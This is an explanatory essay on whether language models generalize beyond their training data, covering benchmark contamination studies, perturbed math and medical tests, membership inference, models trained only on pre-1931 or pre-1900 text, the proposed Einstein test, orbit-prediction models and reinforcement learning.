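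The leading models may have been better at arithmetic, or their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and a company would probably not clean the data for only its largest model. This argument is sensible, but it relies on one model.

### How much a gap can show

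Suppose a model gets 95 percent of 1,000 old problems right and 92 percent of 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 1000) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 2.7 times as large, and luck alone would produce a gap that big less than one time in a hundred. So the gap is probably real. With only 100 problems in each set, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the same gap would mean very little.

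The calculation doesn't explain the gap, though. The model may have seen the old problems, the new ones may be slightly harder, or both. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't separate these causes. To separate them, researchers need to test people or models that have seen neither set, such as Zhang's human solvers.

### GSM-Symbolic: changing the old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. A template for the letter problem might have *P* pages per letter, *F* friends and *T* letters a week to each friend, with the answer 52 × *P* × *F* × *T*. With four pages, three friends and two letters, the answer is 1,248, and a model that had only memorized the original might still answer 624. The researchers generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models.

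For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also fell as the researchers added relevant clauses, such as a further discount on a phone call, but those problems take more work for anyone to solve.

Accuracy fell most when problems included irrelevant clauses. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of the last batch are a bit small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percent on such problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

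Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models on the variants with changed names and numbers. Using a statistical method that treats each original and its variants as related questions, they found a significant change in only 8 models. Drops in the other 12 could have gone undetected, especially with only 100 originals. The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants.

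The variants contain larger numbers than the originals. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns. This evidence is therefore much too narrow to support the claim that language models in general can't reason.

### How the models of 2025 did

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested later models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on several kinds of variant. Some came from GSM-Plus, an earlier collection that also adds distracting sentences and changes the required arithmetic. They created others themselves, changing the story but keeping the numbers and answer. The table gives the average drop in score compared with GSM8K, over 14 combinations of model and setting.

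| Change to the problems | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 |
| New story on top of GSM-Symbolic | 8.3 |
| New story on top of GSM-Plus | 13.5 |

The figures for new stories probably overstate the effect of changing the story. Singh and colleagues tried each rewritten problem on three reference models and discarded many of the problems on which the models agreed. This favours problems that some models get wrong, which other models are likely to get wrong too. Some rewrites also required more calculation. In one, the shopper had "1% of her money" left instead of a stated $11, so the model had to calculate the amount.

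The same study contains more direct evidence of memorization. In some faulty variants, the changed numbers made the recorded answer wrong, and models sometimes gave it anyway. A drop in score has many possible causes, but a model is unlikely to get the recorded answer by working from the new numbers.

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now lowers scores only slightly. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. The model solved 97.9 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the variants. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in 5. However, GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on the variants too.

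### Competence or shallow generalization

The argument for seeing real competence in a small drop is that a model can't recall the answer to a problem nobody had written before, and it would rarely guess a number like 1,248. If it solves nine in ten such problems, it must be carrying out some procedure that works.

Skeptics accept this but question how much the procedure can show. GSM8K includes 7,473 problems meant for training, and the web is full of imitations. A model could learn the patterns of this one type of problem and do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k, because Zhang and colleagues made GSM1k as similar to GSM8K as they could. Spiesberger and colleagues, who found many reworded test problems in Olmo 3's corpus, call a gain *shallow generalization* if it extends to unseen problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Filters that look for matching text don't prevent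 this, because they miss most close variants.

If a model is really competent, it should also cope with changes that make a problem unlike the usual ones. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 GSM-Symbolic originals and tested four models. The stronger ones coped well with paraphrase, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context, which had badly hurt models' performance in 2024, but GPT-4o mini did not. When a problem had an impossible premise, all four models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing this out. They may have learned that school problems always have answers, or they may have noticed the impossibility and tried to be helpful anyway. We can't tell which from the scores.

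If the generalization is shallow, training on close variants of a benchmark's problems should raise scores only on that benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on variants of half the MuSR problems, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66 to about 87 percent. Its score on a related benchmark, a weak control, stayed about the same. But training on reworded MBPP programming exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on unseen MBPP problems and by almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming.

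Neither argument is conclusive. A small drop is good evidence that a model isn't reciting answers, and a student can reasonably rely on the model for more problems of the same type. But a small drop is weak evidence of how the model will do on other types of problem, even ones that use the same arithmetic.

### Swapped words and altered medical exams

Rewording also lowers accuracy on tasks without arithmetic. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in eight language tests with synonyms from a dictionary database. They tested small OLMo and Pythia models, whose training data is public, and confirmed that the synonyms were generally rarer in that data than the original words. Models lost 16 to 28 percent of their accuracy on three tests of common sense and comprehension, and 7 to 16 percent on grammar tests.

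Some of these losses are larger than the percentages suggest. On COPA, where the model chooses the more likely of two causes or effects, the larger OLMo fell from 85 to 65 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. But dictionary synonyms often make sentences awkward, and people might do worse on them too. The models were also far smaller than the commercial ones of 2026.

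Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on expert-level medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29.

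Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching, but the change also makes the question harder. A candidate who roughly knows the diagnosis can often recognise the best treatment in a list, but needs to know more to be sure that every listed treatment is wrong. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* compares models with physicians on a different set of clinical problems. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, and the best models of 2024 and early 2025 scored about 50 percent.

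The wrong options can also give the answer away. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 got 37.7 percent of a set of medical image questions right without the images. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and its score fell to 20 percent, the same as guessing. GPT-5 had evidently been using the original wrong options as clues, either because it remembered the questions or because it had learned how examiners write them.

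*From Small to Large* (2026) extends this kind of test to twelve models that were current in November 2026. When the researchers removed the answer options, two models specialised in medicine lost about 40 percentage points each, more than any other model. The gap between the smaller models and their larger counterparts also grew, from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that chose a small model for its multiple-choice score would therefore overestimate the model's ability.

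The researchers also showed the models only the four answer options and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Some of this may be memorization, but a good doctor who saw four related drugs could also guess what the question was about. The models with the best exam scores were also the best at reconstruction, as one would expect whether they relied on memorization or medical knowledge.

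### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training corpus. The simplest method uses the probability the model assigns to the text, because training on a text raises that probability. But a high probability isn't enough, because a predictable text gets one even if the model wasn't trained on it.

Researchers test such methods on texts that were in the corpus, called *members*, and texts that weren't, called *non-members*. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

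Early methods seemed to work well, but the two groups of texts often differed in ways other than whether the model had trained on them. If the members are old Wikipedia articles and the non-members are articles written after the cutoff, a program can separate them by looking for recent dates. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes programs like this that do better than the published methods without using the model. Small differences in how researchers collect or format the two groups also let a program tell them apart.

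Membership inference attacks lost most of their success when the texts inside and outside the training data were better matched. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model may see each text only once among trillions of tokens, which leaves little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also share so much wording that the distinction between them becomes unclear.

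One of the strongest methods, LiRA, corrects for predictable text by training many *reference models*, some with the text and some without it. The researcher then checks which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than chance, but in practical settings the AUC stayed below 0.7. At an AUC of 0.7, if the method compared one text from the training data with one from outside it, it would rank the wrong text as the likelier training text three times in ten. An outsider also couldn't afford to train dozens of copies of a leading commercial model, even with access to its training data.

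Newer benchmarks at least make the evaluation fair. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes both members and non-members from one randomly ordered stream of training data. Texts used before a copy of the model was saved are members for that copy, and later texts are non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides matched and deliberately mismatched texts for the OLMo 2 models, so researchers can measure how much the mismatch improves a method's results.

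For a closed model, nobody outside the company has examples that are similar to the test problems and certain to be absent from the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without such examples, no one can know how often a method wrongly concludes that a model was trained on a text, however good the method is. GSM8K is easier to test than most benchmarks because GSM1k is a closely matched set that models from 2024 are very unlikely to have seen. Evidence too weak to show whether a model was trained on one problem could still add up over the whole test set.

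Even a reliable method for detecting whether a test question was in the training data would only partly settle whether a model has gone beyond that data. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that membership scores did not help predict which test questions a model got right. A model may fail a question it has seen, or solve one after seeing only a reworded copy.

### Questions newer than the model

Another approach is to test a model only on questions from after its training cutoff, and to keep replacing them as new models appear. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks of this kind because more copies of a fixed set appear every year. When Singh and colleagues rewrote problems from a popular 2022 benchmark, average accuracy fell by 5 percent. It hardly changed for a benchmark from mid-2024, and it didn't fall for one from November 2025. Memorization of the older problems would produce this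 pattern, but the benchmarks also test different skills, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A question with a recent date may still be old in substance. An examiner in 2026 may reuse a problem from a 1990s textbook with new names, and a model may have trained on that textbook. Training cutoffs are also inexact, so a cautious tester uses questions dated at least some months after the cutoff, and turns off web search during the test.

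Comparing scores on questions from before and after the cutoff has the same weakness as the early membership tests, since questions from different years can differ in topic and difficulty. One way to check for this is to give both sets to an older model whose cutoff precedes all the questions. If the older model does equally well on both sets and the newer model does worse on the later one, the newer model's exposure to the earlier questions is the more likely explanation. If both models drop by the same amount, the later questions are probably just harder.

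## Talkie and Machina Mirabilis: models trained only on old text

Testing a model on questions newer than its training cutoff is limited by how few important discoveries appear in the months between the cutoff and the test. Some researchers therefore move the cutoff back by a century. A *vintage* language model trains only on text from before a chosen date, so whatever people learned afterwards should be new to the model. Researchers can then check its answers against those later discoveries. If a model with a 1930 cutoff worked out that a uranium nucleus can split, it would have rediscovered something physicists found in 1938.

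In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented Talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are no longer under copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text, so differences between the two models should come from the training text.

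### Surprise at later events

The first test measured how improbable talkie found the events that came after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and computed the probability *p* that talkie assigned to each. For a description *B* bytes long (a byte is roughly one letter), the surprise is

surprise = −log₂ *p* / *B*

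in bits per byte. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. Suppose a 100-byte description scores 1.0. The model then gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A score of 1.2 would mean 2⁻¹²⁰, which is about a million times less likely, so small differences on this scale matter.

Talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This would be expected if its corpus stopped at about the right date. But descriptions of later events might also be harder for any model to predict. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoff for several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913. It stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, and fell slightly for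 recent events.

Levine and colleagues hope to develop such tests into a measure of how well models forecast. Surprise is so far a poor measure of forecasting, because it depends on how an event is worded as well as on the event itself. A description of a moon landing that mentions NASA contains a name that didn't exist in 1930, and a model could assign that name a very low probability even if it assigned a high one to a moon landing.

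### Learning Python from the prompt

The second test was whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave the problems in the HumanEval benchmark to pairs of vintage and modern models of various sizes. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They measured *pass@100*, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct.

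The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that added two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that enciphers a message by adding 5 to each letter's position in the alphabet, wrapping around at the end, so *a* becomes *f* and *z* becomes *e*. The task was to write a function that deciphers the message. The model copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus, which is correct.

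Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. People were writing about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the idea would not have been new to the model, but using it in a new notation is a real, if modest, generalization.

Luck could also explain the success. A model that mostly copies its examples but occasionally changes a symbol might add the minus sign in 3 percent of its attempts. Over 100 attempts, it would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. To test this explanation, we could compare how often the model made this change with how often it made other one-character changes that leave the program running but wrong. If adding the minus sign was by far the most common change, luck would be a poor explanation.

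### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Talkie scored lower than its modern twin on standard tests of knowledge, but some of the questions would have made no sense to anyone in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap roughly halved. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and on working with numbers.

They suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from different subject matter and partly from bad transcription. Every text in the corpus started out on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" comes out as "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70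 percent.

The style of the questions also affects scores. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent and Talkie's barely changed, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent.

Even so, talkie is a weak model by the standards of 2026. On the original HellaSwag questions it did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. It also isn't a good source on its own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the version of talkie tuned for conversation scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model trained on a great deal of history as well as other text.

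### How Roosevelt got into the corpus

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". That is nearly true for Python, because a few stray modern pages would hardly teach a model to program. It is not true for history. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. (A caption in the report credits this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, while the text says that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly knew about Roosevelt's presidency.)

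A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt's name, since he was already governor of New York, but nobody could have guessed the titles of the laws. The answer also dates the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though Congress passed it in 1933, so an answer that contains errors isn't necessarily a forecast. The larger talkie could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It could sometimes even answer questions about the 1950s, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*.

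Later knowledge can get past a date cutoff when a library records the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book carries a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The catalogue dated each volume by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be listed as Victorian.

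Improving a vintage model can also leak modern information into it. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription software, which uses models that read images, sometimes inserts modern facts into transcripts of old pages. Training a model to hold a conversation is also risky, because nobody in 1930 wrote examples of chatbot dialogue. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller talkie wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted a training response only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a single old passage.

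To estimate how much later information had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues asked the models about events before and after their cutoffs. The conversational talkie gave correct information beyond what was in the question for 53 percent of the 719 earlier events and 0.9 percent of the 1,025 later ones, or about nine. It didn't also give the correct year for any of those nine. The leak is therefore small, but it probably includes more than nine events. If talkie recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, nine correct answers would imply about 17 leaked events. The number could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in far fewer documents, which makes them harder to recall. But some of the nine correct answers may be lucky guesses.

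For a test of discovery, even a tiny leak could be serious. One misdated physics textbook might contain the whole answer.

### Machina Mirabilis and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 to see whether it could reach the physics of the early twentieth century. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations that led to quantum theory and relativity, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether the elevator is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. This led Einstein to treat gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent.

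The model mostly failed. It produced plausible-sounding language about physics that imitated the old texts without connecting the phenomena. Occasionally it did better. Its answer to a question about the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's idea that light arrives in packets, now called photons.

A reader who knows about photons will find this striking, and that makes such a reader a doubtful judge. Einstein's theory, from 1905, gives the greatest energy an escaping electron can have:

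*E* = *hf* − *W*

Here *f* is the frequency of the light, *h* is a constant and *W* is the energy an electron needs to escape the metal. Brightness doesn't appear in the equation, so brighter light should release more electrons but not faster ones. None of this follows from the phrase "separate pulses". The phrase may not be original either, because in the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as many independent pulses in the ether. Searching the model's corpus, as Davydov and colleagues did for SmolLM, could show whether it contains something similar.

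Modern knowledge may also have leaked into Hla's pre-1900 model, which Luo and colleagues call GPT-1900. They note that its conversational training used responses that modern language models wrote freely. Those models were trained on text about photons, so an explanation of light could be influenced by modern physics without mentioning anything later than 1900.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a harder version of this experiment at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

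In May 2026, five researchers published a fuller protocol, also called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the system's developers in advance, then assembles what people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The testers describe the problem scientists faced at the time. A second team acts as the system's research assistant and supplies the result of any experiment it requests that was feasible in the period. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

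A pass would be impressive if no later text had leaked into the training data, but a failure would be hard to interpret because models trained on old text are so weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options, GPT-1900 got 37 percent right, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Its failure to derive relativity is therefore almost no evidence about whether a language model could. Training only on English text is a further handicap for this test, since Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time published in German.

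A larger model's failure would be more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. But in September their project page still listed the larger model as a plan, and *Chronologic*, published that month, used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. In October, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extended the approach to Classical Chinese rather than to a larger English model. Even a trillion tokens would be less than a tenth of the text used to train GPT-6 Astra.

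Another objection is that the prompt can give away part of the discovery. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations to choose from, and much of Einstein's achievement was seeing which ones mattered. If testers describe the photoelectric effect and an accelerating elevator in the prompt, they have already made that choice for the model. The May protocol warns against such a "guiding hand", but it still relies on testers who know what Einstein discovered to describe the problem.

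This matters for an argument in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which distinguishes induction (generalizing from many observations), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and *abduction* (proposing a new explanation). Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that general relativity needed an abductive jump, because there was too little data for induction and the theory's axioms were the premises that deduction would have to start from. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally unable to make such a jump, but accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive work if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

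Hla's experiment can't settle this. The prompt included the elevator thought experiment, which is a large part of the jump, so it gave the model much of what Zahavy thinks a model can't supply. The model still failed at the rest, probably because it was weak rather than because of any special difficulty with abduction. Zahavy's claim about what models can never do rests on a single historical case, and it would be strong evidence against the claim if a model passed the Einstein test without being given the elevator thought experiment.

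Judges who know the answer may read it into a model's vague wording. Testers can reduce this problem by asking for numbers. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory of 1915 roughly doubled this, to 1.7. A model that only rearranged the ideas of 1911 would probably get the smaller figure. The larger figure would be much harder to dismiss than a suggestive phrase.

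The choice of a famous success is harder to correct for. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explains why. Nineteenth-century astronomers had tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, which was sensible because they had found Neptune by the same reasoning about Uranus. A model with a 1911 cutoff that proposed Vulcan would fail the test despite reasoning much as good astronomers had. Conversely, a model might propose a thousand wild theories, including one like Einstein's, but give no way of telling which to believe. A fairer test would use many problems, including some whose promising ideas turned out to be wrong, and would count bad proposals as well as good ones. The May protocol leaves open how many breakthroughs a system has to reproduce.

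In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test modern models, which are more capable than those trained only on old text. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask the model to solve them. But a modern model has read about the discoveries and may recognise them, just as it may recognise a reworded GSM8K problem. For now, researchers have to choose between a capable model that may know the answer and a weak one that probably doesn't.

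### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by generating the training data themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The researchers asked whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

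They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

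where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Given the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly.

In a larger version, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't involve distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a collection of local rules instead of one law. The five formulas shouldn't be taken too literally, since a formula search will return something odd whenever the predictions are poor. But the search itself worked, because it recovered Newton's law every time the researchers applied it to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

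They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had surely read Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. In principle one known value is enough, because for a single planet the force times the squared distance is constant, but most of the predictions were poor. The result shows that a model won't necessarily use a law from its training data when the prompt doesn't name it, though these models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better.

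The orbit model's failure depended on its design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The model had to learn which positions were close together and learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances accurately enough for Newton's law. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up from one prediction to the next.

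With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. A third change led it to Newton's forces: the researchers let it see only the most recent positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

next = 2 × current − previous + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles its sun at distance 1, in units where gravity there produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet's horizontal coordinate was 0.980 and is now 1.000, it would next be 1.020 without gravity. Gravity subtracts 0.2² × 1 = 0.040, giving the correct value of 0.980. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve, but one that sees only two positions can't identify the whole ellipse from those points alone and does best by working out the acceleration.

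This shows that such models can learn Newtonian forces from orbits, but the third change is also a kind of hint. Liu and colleagues knew that two positions are enough because they knew Newton's laws. A researcher without that knowledge could still have tried several window lengths and kept the one that worked best on unfamiliar orbits. If the short window had worked best, the model would have found the forces without anyone needing to know Newton's laws.

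## Reinforcement learning: does training add abilities the starting model lacked?

The orbit models learned from simulated data that people had designed. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks that a checker scores. A search of the human-written text therefore can't show everything the model has practised, including any method it found for itself.

The case that such training can add new abilities, and not just bring out existing ones, is strongest in chess.

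### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. It became stronger than any human player, so its strategies work, and it can't have copied them from people. But it could have rediscovered strategies that grandmasters already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for AlphaZero strategies that grandmasters didn't know.

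For each position, AlphaZero's neural network computes a list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, *v*, for which the product *v·z* is high when the concept is present. To find a *v*, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and required the chosen line to score higher at every step. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which ruled out elementary ideas.

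They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

The next test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of numbers varied. They tried to rebuild each concept from the human directions, then from an equal number of AlphaZero's:

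novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero's directions

Suppose a concept is the pair (3, 4), and that human games vary only in the first number while AlphaZero's games vary only in the second. Directions from the human games can reconstruct (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Directions from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The concept's novelty is the difference between the errors, 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after earlier filtering.

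This shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't show that the concept is absent from human play, let alone that no player knows it. A sample of 17,184 positions is small compared with the recorded history of chess, and the test doesn't cover chess books. Schut and colleagues say that one of their examples, a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, uses a familiar idea. They think the new part may be the plan behind it, in which White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and continues to develop the other pieces.

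Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scores rose, from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Given the number of puzzles each player saw, the four together answered about 13 of 52 correctly before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

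The increase is probably too large to be luck, but no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so some of it may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another. Still, strong players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which is better evidence than the calculation alone that the ideas are new to humanity. Therefore, reinforcement learning can probably produce knowledge that people lack, at least in a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

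### Why language models need some early success

AlphaZero could start from random play because even a bad game of chess often has a winner. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so developers start from a pretrained model, whose attempts are sometimes right. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this starting point also limits training, because most attempts during training resemble what the pretrained model would have written.

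GRPO, a common training method, shows the difficulty. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes attempts with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (In practice a tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The problems it would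 most need to learn from are the ones that teach it nothing.

### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

To find out whether training added an ability, researchers have to know what the starting model could do. A single attempt is a poor guide, because a model may fail a problem once and solve it on the tenth try. They therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are correct, the estimate is

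pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong.

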